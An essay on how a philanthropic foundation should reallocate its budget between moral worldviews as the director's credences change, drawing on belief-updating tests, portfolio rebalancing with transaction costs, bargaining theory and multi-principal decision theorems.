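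Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so someone with a credence of 0.6 should never expect more than 0.24 of total movement over her lifetime. A 10-point swing adds 0.01, so yearly swings of that size would add up to 0.24 in 24 years. A director at 0.6 who expects to swing by 10 points every year for the next thirty years therefore expects to update badly. A director who has swung between 0.6 and 0.5 every year for 24 years, and is back at 0.6, has moved as much as she should have expected to move in reaching certainty, but is no more certain than when she started.

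The limit is an average, though, so a rational person may exceed it through an unusual run of evidence. In the 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single record would be strong evidence of irrationality. By their formula, a rational person who starts at 0.6 has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.64. Someone whose credence moved 10 points a year would take 264 years to reach that total. They regard such bounds as conservative, but even half that time would be far longer than any director's career.

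Pooling many records gives a stronger test. Augenblick and Rabin examined the beliefs of over three thousand forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. A foundation could run the same test on its own staff. Augenblick and Rabin suggest having at least 3 units of movement before trusting the pooled test. Thirty people would produce that much in ten years if each moved by 10 points a year. But the test treats the records as independent, which is doubtful for colleagues who read the same arguments.

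The 20% is also an average over large and small changes. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this holds for moral arguments, the director should discount small changes in her credences and treat large ones as either the right size or too small.

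### Three ways of moving slowly

Partial adjustment closes a fixed fraction of the gap between share and credence each year. Suppose a bucket has a 50% share when the credence in its worldview rises to 70% and stays there. If the foundation closes a quarter of the gap each year, the share rises to 55%, 58.8%, 61.6% and 63.7% over the next four years.

Noise alone justifies a pace as slow as a quarter of the gap a year only if it is large relative to real changes in credence. If a person's considered credence drifts at random and each reading adds an independent error, the best estimate closes a fraction K of the gap between the old estimate and the new reading, where K²/(1 − K) is the variance of a year's real change divided by the variance of the error. For K to be a quarter, the variance of the error must be twelve times that of the real change. This would be true of a director whose considered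 credence moves by about 2 percentage points in a typical year and whose readings are off by about 7.

Under a band rule, the foundation keeps a worldview's share fixed while the credence is within some distance of it, say 10 points, and resets the share to match the credence once the gap is larger. Under scheduled reviews, the foundation resets the share at fixed dates, say every third year, and ignores changes in credence between them.

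To compare the rules, suppose the director's considered credence is 50% for four years and 70% for the next six. Her readings over the ten years are 54, 47, 52, 46, 73, 67, 74, 66, 71 and 69. Every rule starts from a share of 50% and uses only the readings. A rule's total error is the distance between its share and her considered credence, added up over the ten years.

| Rule | Years after the rise until the share is within 5 points of 70% | Number of changes | Points moved in all | Total error |
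|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every reading | 0 | 10 | 77 | 29 |
| Close a quarter of the gap each year | 4 | 10 | 20 | 52 |
| Band of 10 points either side | 0 | 1 | 23 | 18 |
| Review in years 3, 6 and 9 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 33 |

A share that never moved would have a total error of 120. The band has a lower total error than even the rule that follows credences, because it keeps the share fixed through the noise of the first four years and moves it as soon as the real change occurs.

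A band suits this series because the errors are small and the real change is large. If her considered credence had risen only to 59%, and the readings had stayed close to that, the band would have left the share at 50% permanently, while partial adjustment would have brought the share within 3 points of her credence in four years. With scheduled reviews, the delay depends on when the credence changes. Here the rise came one year before a review, but if it had come a year earlier, just after the previous review, the share would have stayed unchanged for two years. Partial adjustment moves the fewest points, but it changes the budget every year, which makes it harder for specialists to plan.

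### What investors do about trading costs

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which an investor wants to keep a certain fraction of her wealth in stocks and the rest in cash. Her holdings drift away from that target as prices move, and every trade back costs money. For the foundation, the target itself is mainly what moves, but in both cases a gap between the actual and target allocations opens by itself and is costly to close.

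The best policy depends on the form of the cost. *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner, 2016) explains that if the cost is proportional to the amount traded, the investor should do nothing inside a "no-trade region" around the target, and at the edge trade just enough to stay inside. If each trade has a fixed cost, she should still wait inside a band, but once outside it she should trade all the way to the target, a policy that *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) analyses. The table follows this second policy. Moving only to the edge of the band would have taken the share to 63% in the fifth year and 64% in the seventh, where it would have stayed.

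A foundation's costs probably take both forms, and some may more than double when the size of the change doubles. A team can absorb a small cut by not replacing people who leave, but halving its budget at once may destroy it. If the cost rises with the square of the cut, one cut of 20 points costs 400 units, while four cuts of 5 points cost 100 in total. Open Philanthropy's practice of spreading cuts over several years makes most sense for costs like these.

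The band should be surprisingly wide. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) argues that investors should accept wide fluctuations around the target even when trading is cheap, because being slightly off target does little harm. In *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024), the width grows with the cube root of the cost, so a cost eight times as large only doubles the width. But Muhle-Karbe and colleagues caution that trading costs do far more damage when expected returns vary over time, because the target keeps moving and the investor misses opportunities while she waits. This caution matters for the director because her target moves every time she changes her mind.

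The same literature also covers other holding rules. Feng, Medo and colleagues (2010), in *Transaction fees and optimal rebalancing in the growth-optimal portfolio*, found that fees can make it best to rebalance only at intervals, but that rebalancing partially each time can raise long-term growth more than choosing the best interval. Finding the right band becomes infeasible with several assets, so *Optimal Rebalancing Frequencies for Multidimensional Portfolios* (2015) looks for the best rebalancing dates instead. A foundation with six or seven buckets might reasonably do the same.

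Finding out what the credences are also takes effort. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2011), in *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs*, study a firm that has to pay to check whether its price is still right and pay again to change it. The firm chooses when to review its price and, at each review, whether to change it. In an earlier version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues cite survey evidence that firms review prices infrequently and that few reviews lead to a change. For the director, this would mean combining reviews with a band. In the ten-year example, reviewing every third year and moving only if the gap is above 10 points gives one change and a total error of 35.

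### How much switching must cost

While the share lags behind her credence, the director funds a worldview she now finds less likely, which is what Lloyd condemns in the dead-hand argument. Whether the lag is worthwhile depends on its benefits and drawbacks.

Assume, as before, that each worldview values only its own cause and that value rises with the logarithm of the money spent. The director's credence in the animal-inclusive worldview has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. If hens get a fraction s of the budget, the part of expected value that depends on s is

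0.6 ln s + 0.4 ln(1 − s),

which is largest when s is 0.6. If she leaves hens at 40%, expected value is lower by 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.081. A 7.8% cut to a correctly divided budget would do the same harm. Refusing to move therefore costs her the equivalent of 7.8 units a year, and even a switching cost of 30 units would pay for itself within four years.

A gradual move is much easier to defend. Suppose she raises the hens' share to 45%, 50%, 55% and finally 60% over four years. Compared with moving at once, she loses about 4.4 units in the first year, 2.0 in the second, 0.5 in the third and nothing in the fourth, or about 7 units in all. So spreading the move over four years is worthwhile if it avoids at least 7 units of waste, roughly a third of the 20 units a year she is moving. A sudden change could easily waste that much if the hen team had no good use for 20 extra units in its first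 year, but it might waste almost nothing if the team were experienced and had a queue of good proposals.

These figures depend on how quickly returns diminish. If value rises with the square root of spending, the best share for hens rises from 31% to 69% when the credences swap, and keeping the old share loses the equivalent of 14.8 units a year instead of 7.8.

Small gaps between share and credence cost little under either assumption. With logarithmic returns, a gap of d costs about d²/0.48 of the budget each year when the credence is near 0.6, so a 5-point gap costs about half a unit of a 100-unit budget. This formula helps estimate how wide a band should be. Suppose the director's credence moves in many small random steps, adding up to about 5 points in a typical year, and that every reallocation costs 2 units, whatever its size. If the band extends a distance w on either side of the share,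 her credence leaves it every w²/0.0025 years on average, so reallocations cost 0.005/w² units a year. The average squared gap inside the band is w²/6, which costs about 100w²/2.88 units a year. The total cost is lowest when w is about 0.11, which means reallocating roughly every five years. If a reallocation cost only a twentieth as much, the best w would still be about 0.05.

So a band of about 10 points either side is reasonable for a foundation that loses 2% of a year's budget every time it reorganises. The same arithmetic counts against slow adjustment after a large change. In the earlier example, a worldview's credence falls from 50% to 1%. If the director closes a quarter of the gap each year, that worldview still gets nearly 38% of the next budget, which is equivalent to losing 34 or 35 units in that year alone. Few switching costs could justify that. With a band, the director moves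 the money at once, although any fixed threshold also gives people a reason to push a credence just past it.

Bands make the shares depend on the past. Suppose two foundations both have 59% credence in a worldview, but one starts by giving it a 50% share and the other 68%. With a 10-point band, neither moves, so their shares stay 18 points apart despite their equal credences. Lloyd's procedure rules out differences that come only from past credences. The foundations can answer that their present circumstances also differ, because each has staff and contacts suited to its present budget and would incur losses if that budget changed. That answer justifies a band only as wide as those losses warrant.

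## The case for rules agreed in advance

Before the theory-agents know which of them the next argument will favour, each may accept terms that it would refuse afterwards. Those terms can leave all of them better off, which is the main attraction of an advance agreement over following or holding.

### Planning ahead and deciding afresh

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, describes someone who has 50% credence in each of two moral theories and is about to read a new argument. The argument will raise her credence in one of the theories, say to 60%, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a compromise, worth 4 on both theories, and a specialised option, worth 5 on whichever theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

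Gustafsson applies My Favourite Theory, the rule that people should act on the theory they find most credible. Someone who follows it takes the specialised option whichever theory the argument supports. If the first theory is true, Bayes' rule gives the argument a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so the expected value of always specialising is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always compromising gives 4. The figures are the same if the second theory is true, so always specialising does worse on every theory the person takes seriously.

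Before she reads the argument, both theories favour the plan to compromise. Afterwards, the theory she now finds more likely favours dropping it, even though she had planned for both possible outcomes. This is dynamic inconsistency, as in Lloyd's insurance case.

The case is awkward for My Favourite Theory, which once seemed safe from such trouble. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that the rule prescribes consistent choices over time without comparing value between theories. They said its main rivals either need such comparisons or are vulnerable to moral versions of a money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but leave the trader worse off than she began. The damage in the later case comes from a change in credence that the agent can foresee, not from trading in a circle.

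Gustafsson extends the result to several other rules that avoid comparing theories. Proportional division fails in the same case if the choice is about money, though it isn't one of those rules. Suppose she spends 60% as the favoured theory recommends and 40% as the other does. The favoured theory gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, and the other gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. Whichever theory is true, she should expect 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.64 on that theory, which is less than 4. To avoid this, the theory-agents have to bargain before the news, because afterwards any move towards the compromise makes the agent that is ahead worse off.

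Someone who resolves to compromise, and then does so when she encounters the argument, avoids the loss. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It is hard for a person on her own, because she has to act against the theory she now finds more credible. It is easier for a foundation, whose board can adopt a rule and hold the director to it.

### One budget, two prices

A foundation can waste money in a similar way when no credence changes. Suppose the director gives 60 units to nets and 40 to hens in each of two years. In the first year, the last unit spent on nets buys 10 years of healthy human life, and the last unit spent on hens buys 500 hen-years outside cages. In the second year, opportunities worsen for nets and improve for hens, so the last units buy 5 human years and 1,000 hen-years. She has acted as though a human year were worth 50 hen-years in the first year and 200 in the second.

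Critics of worldview diversification object to these shifting trade-offs between human years and hen-years because they are a sign of waste. If the director had moved one unit from hens to nets in the first year and one unit back in the second, she would have gained 5 human years and 500 hen-years. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it is better by one party's standards and no worse by anyone else's. A policy is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

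Some defenders reply that a foundation divided between worldviews is like a group of people, and nobody expects a group to have a single set of values. That explains the two prices but not the waste, since people with different values would have agreed to the swap.

A better reply is that the fixed yearly budgets are at fault. A foundation with only one worldview would waste money in the same way if it spent the same sum every year regardless of the opportunities available. Here the net bucket could spend one unit of its second-year budget in the first year, and the hen bucket could save one unit for the second year. That produces exactly the same gains without a trade between the buckets.

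The critics would prefer the foundation to estimate and keep to a single exchange rate between human years, hen-years and everything else it buys. They concede that nobody can yet estimate such rates well, especially for work on the long-term future. The worldviews' representatives could negotiate a rate instead, but it would depend on arbitrary factors such as who bargained harder. The critics' proposal also assumes that the funder has one coherent set of values to discover, but funders who divide their money between worldviews usually do so because they doubt this.

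To show how odd the prices could become, the critics imagine a world in which every animal but one koala has died. The whole animal bucket would still be spent on the koala, however many people the money could save. This is a fair objection to buckets assigned to causes, but the director's second bucket is assigned to the animal-inclusive worldview, in which humans matter as well as hens, so in that world its money would go to nets.

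The foundation keeps separate buckets partly to protect each worldview in case another is badly wrong, but trade between buckets can remove that protection. Suppose the people who run a bucket for reducing risks from AI become more alarmed every year, and each year they borrow from the hen bucket and promise to repay when they are less worried. They could restore some of the protection by stating beforehand what evidence would make them more or less alarmed.

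Moving the shares from year to year can also waste money. Suppose both years offer the same opportunities and value rises with the logarithm of spending. If nets get 60 units and then 40, while hens get 40 and then 60, each programme achieves as much as it would with about 49 units a year (√(60 × 40) ≈ 48.99). An even split would give each programme 50 units a year, so moving the shares wastes about 2% of the money. If the shares went from 80/20 to 20/80, the loss would be 20%.

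The agents could agree on the even split only if they knew the credences were going to swap, and a coherent director can't know that about her own credences. She can know that they may well move, and that they could move in either direction, so an agreement has to cover both possibilities.

### Deals about what the world turns out to be like

In 2018, Karnofsky described an agreement of this sort between the agents for a long-term and a near-term worldview. They agree on two thresholds for the risk that civilisation permanently collapses within 100 years. If the risk seems to rise above the upper threshold, the long-term buckets get more than their original allocation. If it seems to fall below the lower threshold, the near-term buckets get more than theirs.

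Karnofsky thought that some pair of thresholds would benefit both sides in expectation, and a simple example supports this. Suppose high risk and low risk are equally likely, and there are 100 units to divide. The long-term agent values a unit for its causes at 4 if the risk is high and 1 if it is low. The near-term agent always values a unit for its own causes at 1. With 50 units each, the long-term agent expects 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 = 125, and the near-term agent expects 50. Suppose they agree instead that long-term causes will get 80 units if the risk is high and 10 if it is low, with the rest going to near-term causes. The long-term agent now expects 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 10 = 165, and the near-term agent expects 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 90 = 55.

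The shares in this example end up at 80/20 or 10/90 although the director's credence in each worldview never changes. A following rule would have left them at 50/50. The near-term agent gives up money when the other agent has the most use for it, in exchange for a larger amount when the other agent has the least. It makes this trade without conceding anything about the importance of the distant future.

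Karnofsky used the term "fairness agreement" for honouring a deal that agents representing the worldviews never made but would have made earlier, when they knew less. Suppose the foundation investigates the risks to civilisation and finds them larger than anyone could reasonably have expected. It then gives the long-term buckets more, as though the agents had signed the deal before the investigation. If the risks turn out smaller than expected, it gives those buckets less. He expected the long-term worldview to do well under such an agreement. If he was right about advanced AI, this was an unusually good time to influence the distant future, and few other funders were trying to.

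The agents never wrote down a forecast, so the director has to reconstruct their expectations when she already knows how large the risks are. An opponent of long-term spending can say that any sensible person would have expected serious risks, so the long-term buckets are owed nothing extra, while a supporter can say that the size of the risks surprised everyone. Karnofsky felt unsettled about how to identify such agreements in practice. The foundation could avoid most of this problem by writing down an agreement in advance and naming a source for the risk estimate.

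### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

The two agents in that example agreed on how likely each level of risk was. But worldviews often include different beliefs about facts, and agents with different beliefs will want to bet with each other.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such bets imply for two parties, such as two countries or a couple with a domestic robot, who jointly own a machine that makes decisions for both of them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated the result, calling the parties "principals", and noted that the decision-maker could also be a corporation.

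In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either cut a cake in half or give it all to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

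A robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests couldn't do this. If Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, it would cut the cake in half whatever the colour. If her weight were higher, it would always give her everything, and if it were lower, it would always give Bob everything. Under any fixed weights, at least one of them would expect less than 27, so the weights have to depend on what the robot sees.

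The theorem gives the exact form of this dependence. Let w₁ and w₂ be the principals' initial weights, and let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that their initial beliefs gave to what the decision-maker has since observed. A policy is efficient if and only if, for some initial weights, it always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂],

where E₁[U₁] is how well the first principal expects the action to serve her own interests, given what has been observed, and E₂[U₂] is the same for the second. Each principal's weight is thus multiplied by the probability that she gave to what actually happened.

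The proof uses an imaginary coin. An efficient policy must maximise some weighted sum of the principals' expectations at the start. That sum is also what a single decision-maker would expect if a hidden coin had settled, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, which principal's beliefs were true and whose interests counted. When she observes o, she should update her probabilities for how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule multiplies w₁ by P₁(o) and w₂ by P₂(o). The weights aren't beliefs about which principal is right, although they change in the same way as such beliefs would.

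Suppose the foundation starts with equal weights for its two worldviews. The agent for the animal-inclusive worldview gives a 90% probability to most companies keeping their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and the human-centred agent gives it 30%. Each weight is multiplied by the probability its agent gave to what happened, and the results are rescaled to sum to 100%. If most companies keep their promises, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the weights become 75% and 25%. Otherwise, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the weights become 12.5% and 87.5%. If returns are logarithmic and each agent values only its own cause, these weights are also the best shares of resources. With other returns, the best shares are different but move in the same direction.

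This is a surprising rule for a foundation, since a worldview could gain influence over moral questions because its supporters were good at predicting what supermarkets would do. But both agents prefer these terms to fixed weights when they sign, because each expects to win the bet.

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. In practice, disagreements often shrink once people share what they know. In a foundation, one director may also have to supply both sets of predictions, and she could easily adjust them to get the result she wants. The rule therefore needs forecasts that people from each camp have recorded before the event.

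Someone also has to make the losing agent hand over what it owes. Critch and Russell say that such contracts might help negotiations, provided the principals remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled. Lloyd, who would let a theory's old claims shrink along with the credence in it, wouldn't always enforce them. Plant, in an essay published by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, gives the agents a reason to cooperate. He supposes that each agent is entitled to a share of future resources as well as present ones, so a stronger agent that forces its wishes on a weaker one today can expect no help when it wants the weaker agent's resources later. But if credence in the weaker theory has collapsed, its agent will have almost nothing to withhold, and the agreement will hold only if the director or the board enforces it.

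When the principals have the same beliefs about everything that might be observed, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the weights never move. This special case, which Critch and Russell derive, is an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A foundation's human-centred and animal-inclusive agents might agree on all the facts about cages, promises and prices, and differ only on whether hens count. If they also expect the same moral arguments to persuade the director, nothing she observes can shift the weights. Critch and Russell's theorem therefore supports shifting the weights after a purely moral change of mind only if the agents differ over which moral arguments will persuade her.

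### Would the agents agree to fix their shares?

Suppose a director has 0.5 credence in each of two worldviews, each represented by an agent, and is about to review the moral arguments. The review will leave her with 0.8 credence in one worldview and 0.2 in the other, and she thinks each worldview is equally likely to get the 0.8. The agents can agree now to fix each worldview's share of resources at 50%, or to let the shares follow her credences. Each agent values only its own cause, and the value is the square root of that cause's share. None of the works discussed so far contains the calculation that follows.

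If the agents fix the shares, each gets √0.5 = 0.707. If the shares follow, the director's probabilities give each agent an average of

0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.671.

Fixing the shares seems better for both agents. When returns diminish, losing 30 points of share hurts an agent more than gaining 30 points helps, and a fixed share insures each agent against that loss.

The agents wouldn't use the director's probabilities, though. As with Lloyd's oracle, each expects the review to come out as it would if its own theory were true. By the same step that Gustafsson uses, the probability that the review favours a theory, given that the theory is true, is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. Each agent therefore expects

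0.8 × √0.8 + 0.2 × √0.2 = 0.805

from following, which is well above 0.707. Both would vote to let the shares follow, because both expect to win.

The director has reason to agree with them rather than overrule them, even though she knows that they can't both win. She wants to do good by the standards of the true theory, whichever it is, and if a theory is true, her review has a 0.8 chance of favouring it. Her own expectation is therefore also 0.805. The lower figure, 0.671, is how well the net programme can expect to do whether or not nets are the right thing to fund. Somebody who runs the programme may care about that, but the director isn't trying to maximise it.

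The result depends on how fast returns diminish. Let p be the present credence in a theory, q the future credence, and s the share that the theory's cause receives. Let the value of s be s^(1−g)/(1−g), or ln s when g is 1. Returns diminish faster when g is higher. Economists call g the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A square-root function corresponds to g = 0.5.

By Bayes' rule, an agent that is certain of its theory multiplies the director's probability for each value of q by q/p. Its expectation of q^(1−g) is therefore E[q^(2−g)]/p, where E is the average on the director's probabilities. This gives

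value of following = E[q^(2−g)] / (p(1−g))

value of fixing = p^(2−g) / (p(1−g)).

Following is better if the function x^(2−g)/(1−g) is higher on average over the possible values of q than at their mean, p, which is the case when the function curves upwards. Its second derivative is (2 − g)x^(−g), which has the same sign as 2 − g. (For g = 1 the function is x ln x, and the same test works.) So a theory-agent prefers following if g is below 2, prefers fixing if g is above 2, and is indifferent if g is exactly 2. This threshold doesn't depend on the present credence or on how far it may move.

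The table applies this to the director's review. The last column gives the best share for the favoured worldview under an efficient contract with equal initial weights.

| g | Guaranteed share that would be as good as following | Better of the two rules | Best share once credence has risen to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | Following | 94% |
| 1 | 61% | Following | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | Neither | 67% |
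| 3 | 40% | Fixing | 61% |

The last column comes from Critch's theorem. The agents may agree on every fact about nets and hens, but one thinks the review has a 0.8 probability of favouring the first worldview and the other thinks it has a 0.2 probability. If the review does favour it, their weights therefore move from 50/50 to 80/20, just as the director's credences do. With logarithmic returns, following the credences is the efficient contract. If returns diminish faster, the agents would agree to a smaller move, but even when g is 3, they would do better to let the first worldview's share rise to 61% than to fix it at 50%.

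A g of 2 is quite extreme, because it means halving a cause's budget would do as much harm as an unlimited increase could do good. Karnofsky's rough guess that ten times the money would do twice the good implies a g of about 0.7. g is lower still if other donors provide most of a field's money, since one foundation's share then makes little difference to the total. A g above 2 is more plausible when a bucket supports a small field almost alone and a cut could close the only organisations in it. The agent for such a worldview might reasonably ask for a guaranteed minimum and let the rest of its share follow the credences.

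The agents also have to trust the review. With square-root returns, an agent prefers following only if it thinks the review has at least a 58% chance of favouring its theory. If it suspected that eloquence or fashion would decide the matter, it would put the chance near 50% and ask for fixed shares. People should want the money to follow the director's changes of mind if they think those changes usually bring her closer to the truth, but not if they think the changes are mostly noise. Much of the disagreement between following and holding may therefore be about how reliable her changes of mind are.

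### How far back, and how wide

The result of an agreement can depend on when it is made. In the example about the risk of collapse, the long-term bucket gets 80 units if the agents sign before anyone knows that the risk is high. If they sign afterwards, it gets 50, because the near-term agent no longer has anything to gain from a deal. Karnofsky asks what the worldviews would have agreed to when they knew less, so that the terms are set while both sides can still gain from a deal.

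It is hard to say how early the agents should sign. If they sign just before the foundation starts to study the risks, they can still use the director's credences to set each agent's share. If they sign before she has thought about morality at all, there are no credences to use. They might settle on equal shares, or refuse to sign until they know what they own. If they did sign that early, her present credences would affect the shares only through the terms they had agreed.

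The agreement also has to cover some range of choices, which brings back the problem of small worlds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with Jenny, who has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping homeless people and strongly opposes killing.

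If the agents bargain over each choice separately, the Nash bargaining solution has Jenny flip a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, the expected value is 0 on both theories. If the agents bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice that matters less to it, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reduce the risk of extinction. This outcome is worth 9 out of a possible 10 on each theory.

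Plant gives a less dramatic case. A student has 40% credence in a theory that prioritises preventing human extinction and 60% in one that prioritises relieving poverty. She has to choose between a career in AI safety and one in international development, and she will also have money to give away. If the agents divide each resource separately, she spends 60% of her working life in international development and 40% in AI safety, and probably achieves little in either. If they bargain over both together, she can specialise in one field and give much more money to the other. Suppose her career and her donations count for 100 units each. The poverty agent owns 120 of the 200 units, so it could take her whole career and 20 units of her donations, leaving 80 for AI safety.

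So wider bargains are better, but no one can bargain over everything, and any narrower bargain has arbitrary limits. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness usually gets the same answer whether she takes her choices together or separately. Plant replies that planning a life is complicated even for people without moral doubts, and that they still make plans. In the first draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising. In the published version, from 2024, they call the question open.

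For a foundation, the range of choices could even include other people's money. Karnofsky imagined finding two worldviews equally appealing and then learning that one of them in effect guided 99% of the world's philanthropy. He thought this would be a reason to give more to the neglected one. If the agents bargained over all philanthropic money, the foundation would give all of its own to the neglected worldview, but if they bargained over only the foundation's money, they would split it evenly. Bargaining theory doesn't determine which total is right.

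A foundation that writes its agreement down can at least decide these matters explicitly. The agreement dates from the day the board signs it, and it can list the budgets, events and forecasts it covers. But the board can only write terms for worldviews and events that somebody has thought of. If the director later becomes convinced by a worldview that nobody had considered, that worldview will have had no agent at the signing, and the other agents will already have divided the money among themselves.

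## Savings, unfinished projects and promises

When the director's credences change, her buckets will rarely hold exactly what their shares gave them. One may have years of savings while another has already spent future income, and either may have unfinished projects or promises to people outside the foundation. A rule for dividing new income doesn't determine what should happen to these balances, projects and promises.

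### Who keeps the savings

The foundation could regularly pool whatever money remains and divide it again by current credence, but a reader of Lloyd's paper objected in an online comment that this is unfair to agents that save. For example, suppose two agents have credence 0.5 each and have received 50 units each. The human-centred agent spends all its money this year, while the animal-inclusive agent saves all of its money for a better opportunity. When the foundation pools the remaining 50 units, each agent gets 25. In total, the human-centred agent gets to spend 75 units and the animal-inclusive agent 25, although the credences never changed.

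It isn't clear that Lloyd is committed to this. He gives each agent a share of the decision-maker's resources at each choice, and if those resources include old savings, the agents that saved lose out. But in his example of Kathleen's career, an agent that earns wages adds them to its own stock of wealth. This suggests agents keep what they save, at least while credences stay the same.

The objection holds against simple pooling. An agent that expects a 30% share of next year's pot gets back 0.3 units for every unit it saves, so it will save only for opportunities more than 3.3 times as good as today's. If it can borrow from the pot, it gives up only 0.3 units later for each unit it borrows, and the other agents lose the remaining 0.7.

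The agents' optimism about new arguments weakens the temptation. Before a review that will move a credence of 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, each agent expects an average share of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Getting back 0.68 of a unit is still worse than keeping the whole unit.

In a simple model, the foundation receives 100 units this year and nothing next year, both years offer the same opportunities, and returns are logarithmic. Two agents own 50 units each. If they have separate accounts, each spends 25 units a year. If they share a pot, they spend too much this year. Each spends 33.3 units, which leaves 33.3 in the pot, or 16.7 each for next year. Neither wants to spend more, because one more unit would raise its spending this year by 3% but shrink the pot by 3%, which would cut its spending next year by the same percentage. Each achieves as much as it would by spending 23.6 units in both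 years, so pooling wastes about 6% of the money.

The waste grows with the number of agents. With five, only a sixth of the money would last until the second year. The arrangement may still suit small worldviews. If two agents have shares of 60% and 40%, both again spend 33.3 units in the first year. The smaller agent then does as well as it would with 21.1 units a year, compared with 20 from a separate account. The larger agent does only as well as it would with 25.8 units a year, compared with 30 from a separate account. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the smallest agent would spend its own 20 units and borrow another 5.

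Economists have found a similar bias in governments. Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, model policymakers who alternate in office and disagree about which public goods to buy. These policymakers run up more debt than a single planner would, especially if they disagree strongly or the current government is unlikely to win re-election.

The reason is clearest in *Voting on the Budget Deficit* (Tabellini and Alesina 1988), where citizens vote on how much to borrow. A majority that is sure to stay in control balances the budget. If it may lose control to people who would spend only on a good it doesn't value, it prefers to borrow, because repaying the debt may cut only that spending. Suppose income is 100 in each of two years, value is the square root of spending, and the majority wants only one good and has a 50% chance of keeping control.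 In this model, it would borrow 60 from the second year, spending 160 in the first and leaving 40 for the second.

The bias can also reverse. If future majorities will buy some of both goods, today's majority has a reason to save, since a bigger budget later protects it against getting very little of what it wants. When returns diminish fast enough, this reason outweighs the incentive to overspend, and the majority runs a surplus. The animal-inclusive worldview counts humans as well as hens, so its money may buy some things that the human-centred agent values. The human-centred agent would therefore have less reason to spend everything now than if the two worldviews had nothing in common.

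Unlike the voters, who expect later majorities to have different tastes, the director expects her later credences to be better informed than her present ones, so she has good reason to leave money for her later self to allocate. The agents, or the staff who run the buckets in a real foundation, are the ones tempted to spend early.

The incentive to spend before losing credence is strongest when one worldview regards another's grants as harmful. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, Persson and Svensson (1989) consider a government that favours low public spending and knows that a higher-spending government will replace it. If it is stubborn enough, it borrows more than it otherwise would, which restrains its successor. Jane's case, in which she was split between funding a fertility programme and funding contraception, is similar. An agent that expected to lose credence could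 spend all the money, both to fund its own programme and to keep money from the opposing one.

Separate accounts remove most of these incentives, because agents keep everything they save and have to repay everything they borrow. Lloyd also requires agents to pay off any debts they start with before they donate anything. That is probably too strict as a general rule, since an agent that expects to have more money later might reasonably borrow for an urgent opportunity.

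However, separate accounts don't settle what should happen when credence in a worldview collapses. The reader who objected to pooling also thought that a worldview with almost no remaining support shouldn't keep everything it had gained. So the foundation has to move some savings when credences change, and it needs a rule for how much.

### Rules for moving savings

Suppose the director has 50% credence in the human-centred worldview, 30% in the animal-inclusive one and 20% in a long-term one. The foundation has spent quickly from the human-centred bucket and saved in the animal-inclusive one, so each now holds 40% of the savings, and the long-term bucket holds the remaining 20%. The director's credence then falls to 30% in the human-centred worldview, rises to 50% in the animal-inclusive one and stays at 20% in the long-term one.

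A full reset divides the savings according to the new credences, so the buckets get 30%, 50% and 20%. This is the same as pooling, because the animal-inclusive bucket would have received the same 50% of what remained if it had saved nothing.

The online comment describes two alternatives. The first multiplies each bucket's savings by the factor by which its credence changed, then rescales the results to add up to the original total. The factors are 0.6, 1.67 and 1, which turn 40, 40 and 20 into 24, 66.7 and 20. These add up to 110.7, so after rescaling the buckets have 21.7%, 60.2% and 18.1%. The long-term bucket's share falls by nearly two percentage points, although the director's credence in it has not changed.

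The other alternative adds the change in credence, in percentage points, to each bucket's savings. The human-centred bucket loses 20 points and ends with 20%, the animal-inclusive bucket gains 20 points and ends with 60%, and the long-term bucket stays at 20%. The animal-inclusive bucket's share is still 10 points above its credence because of its earlier saving.

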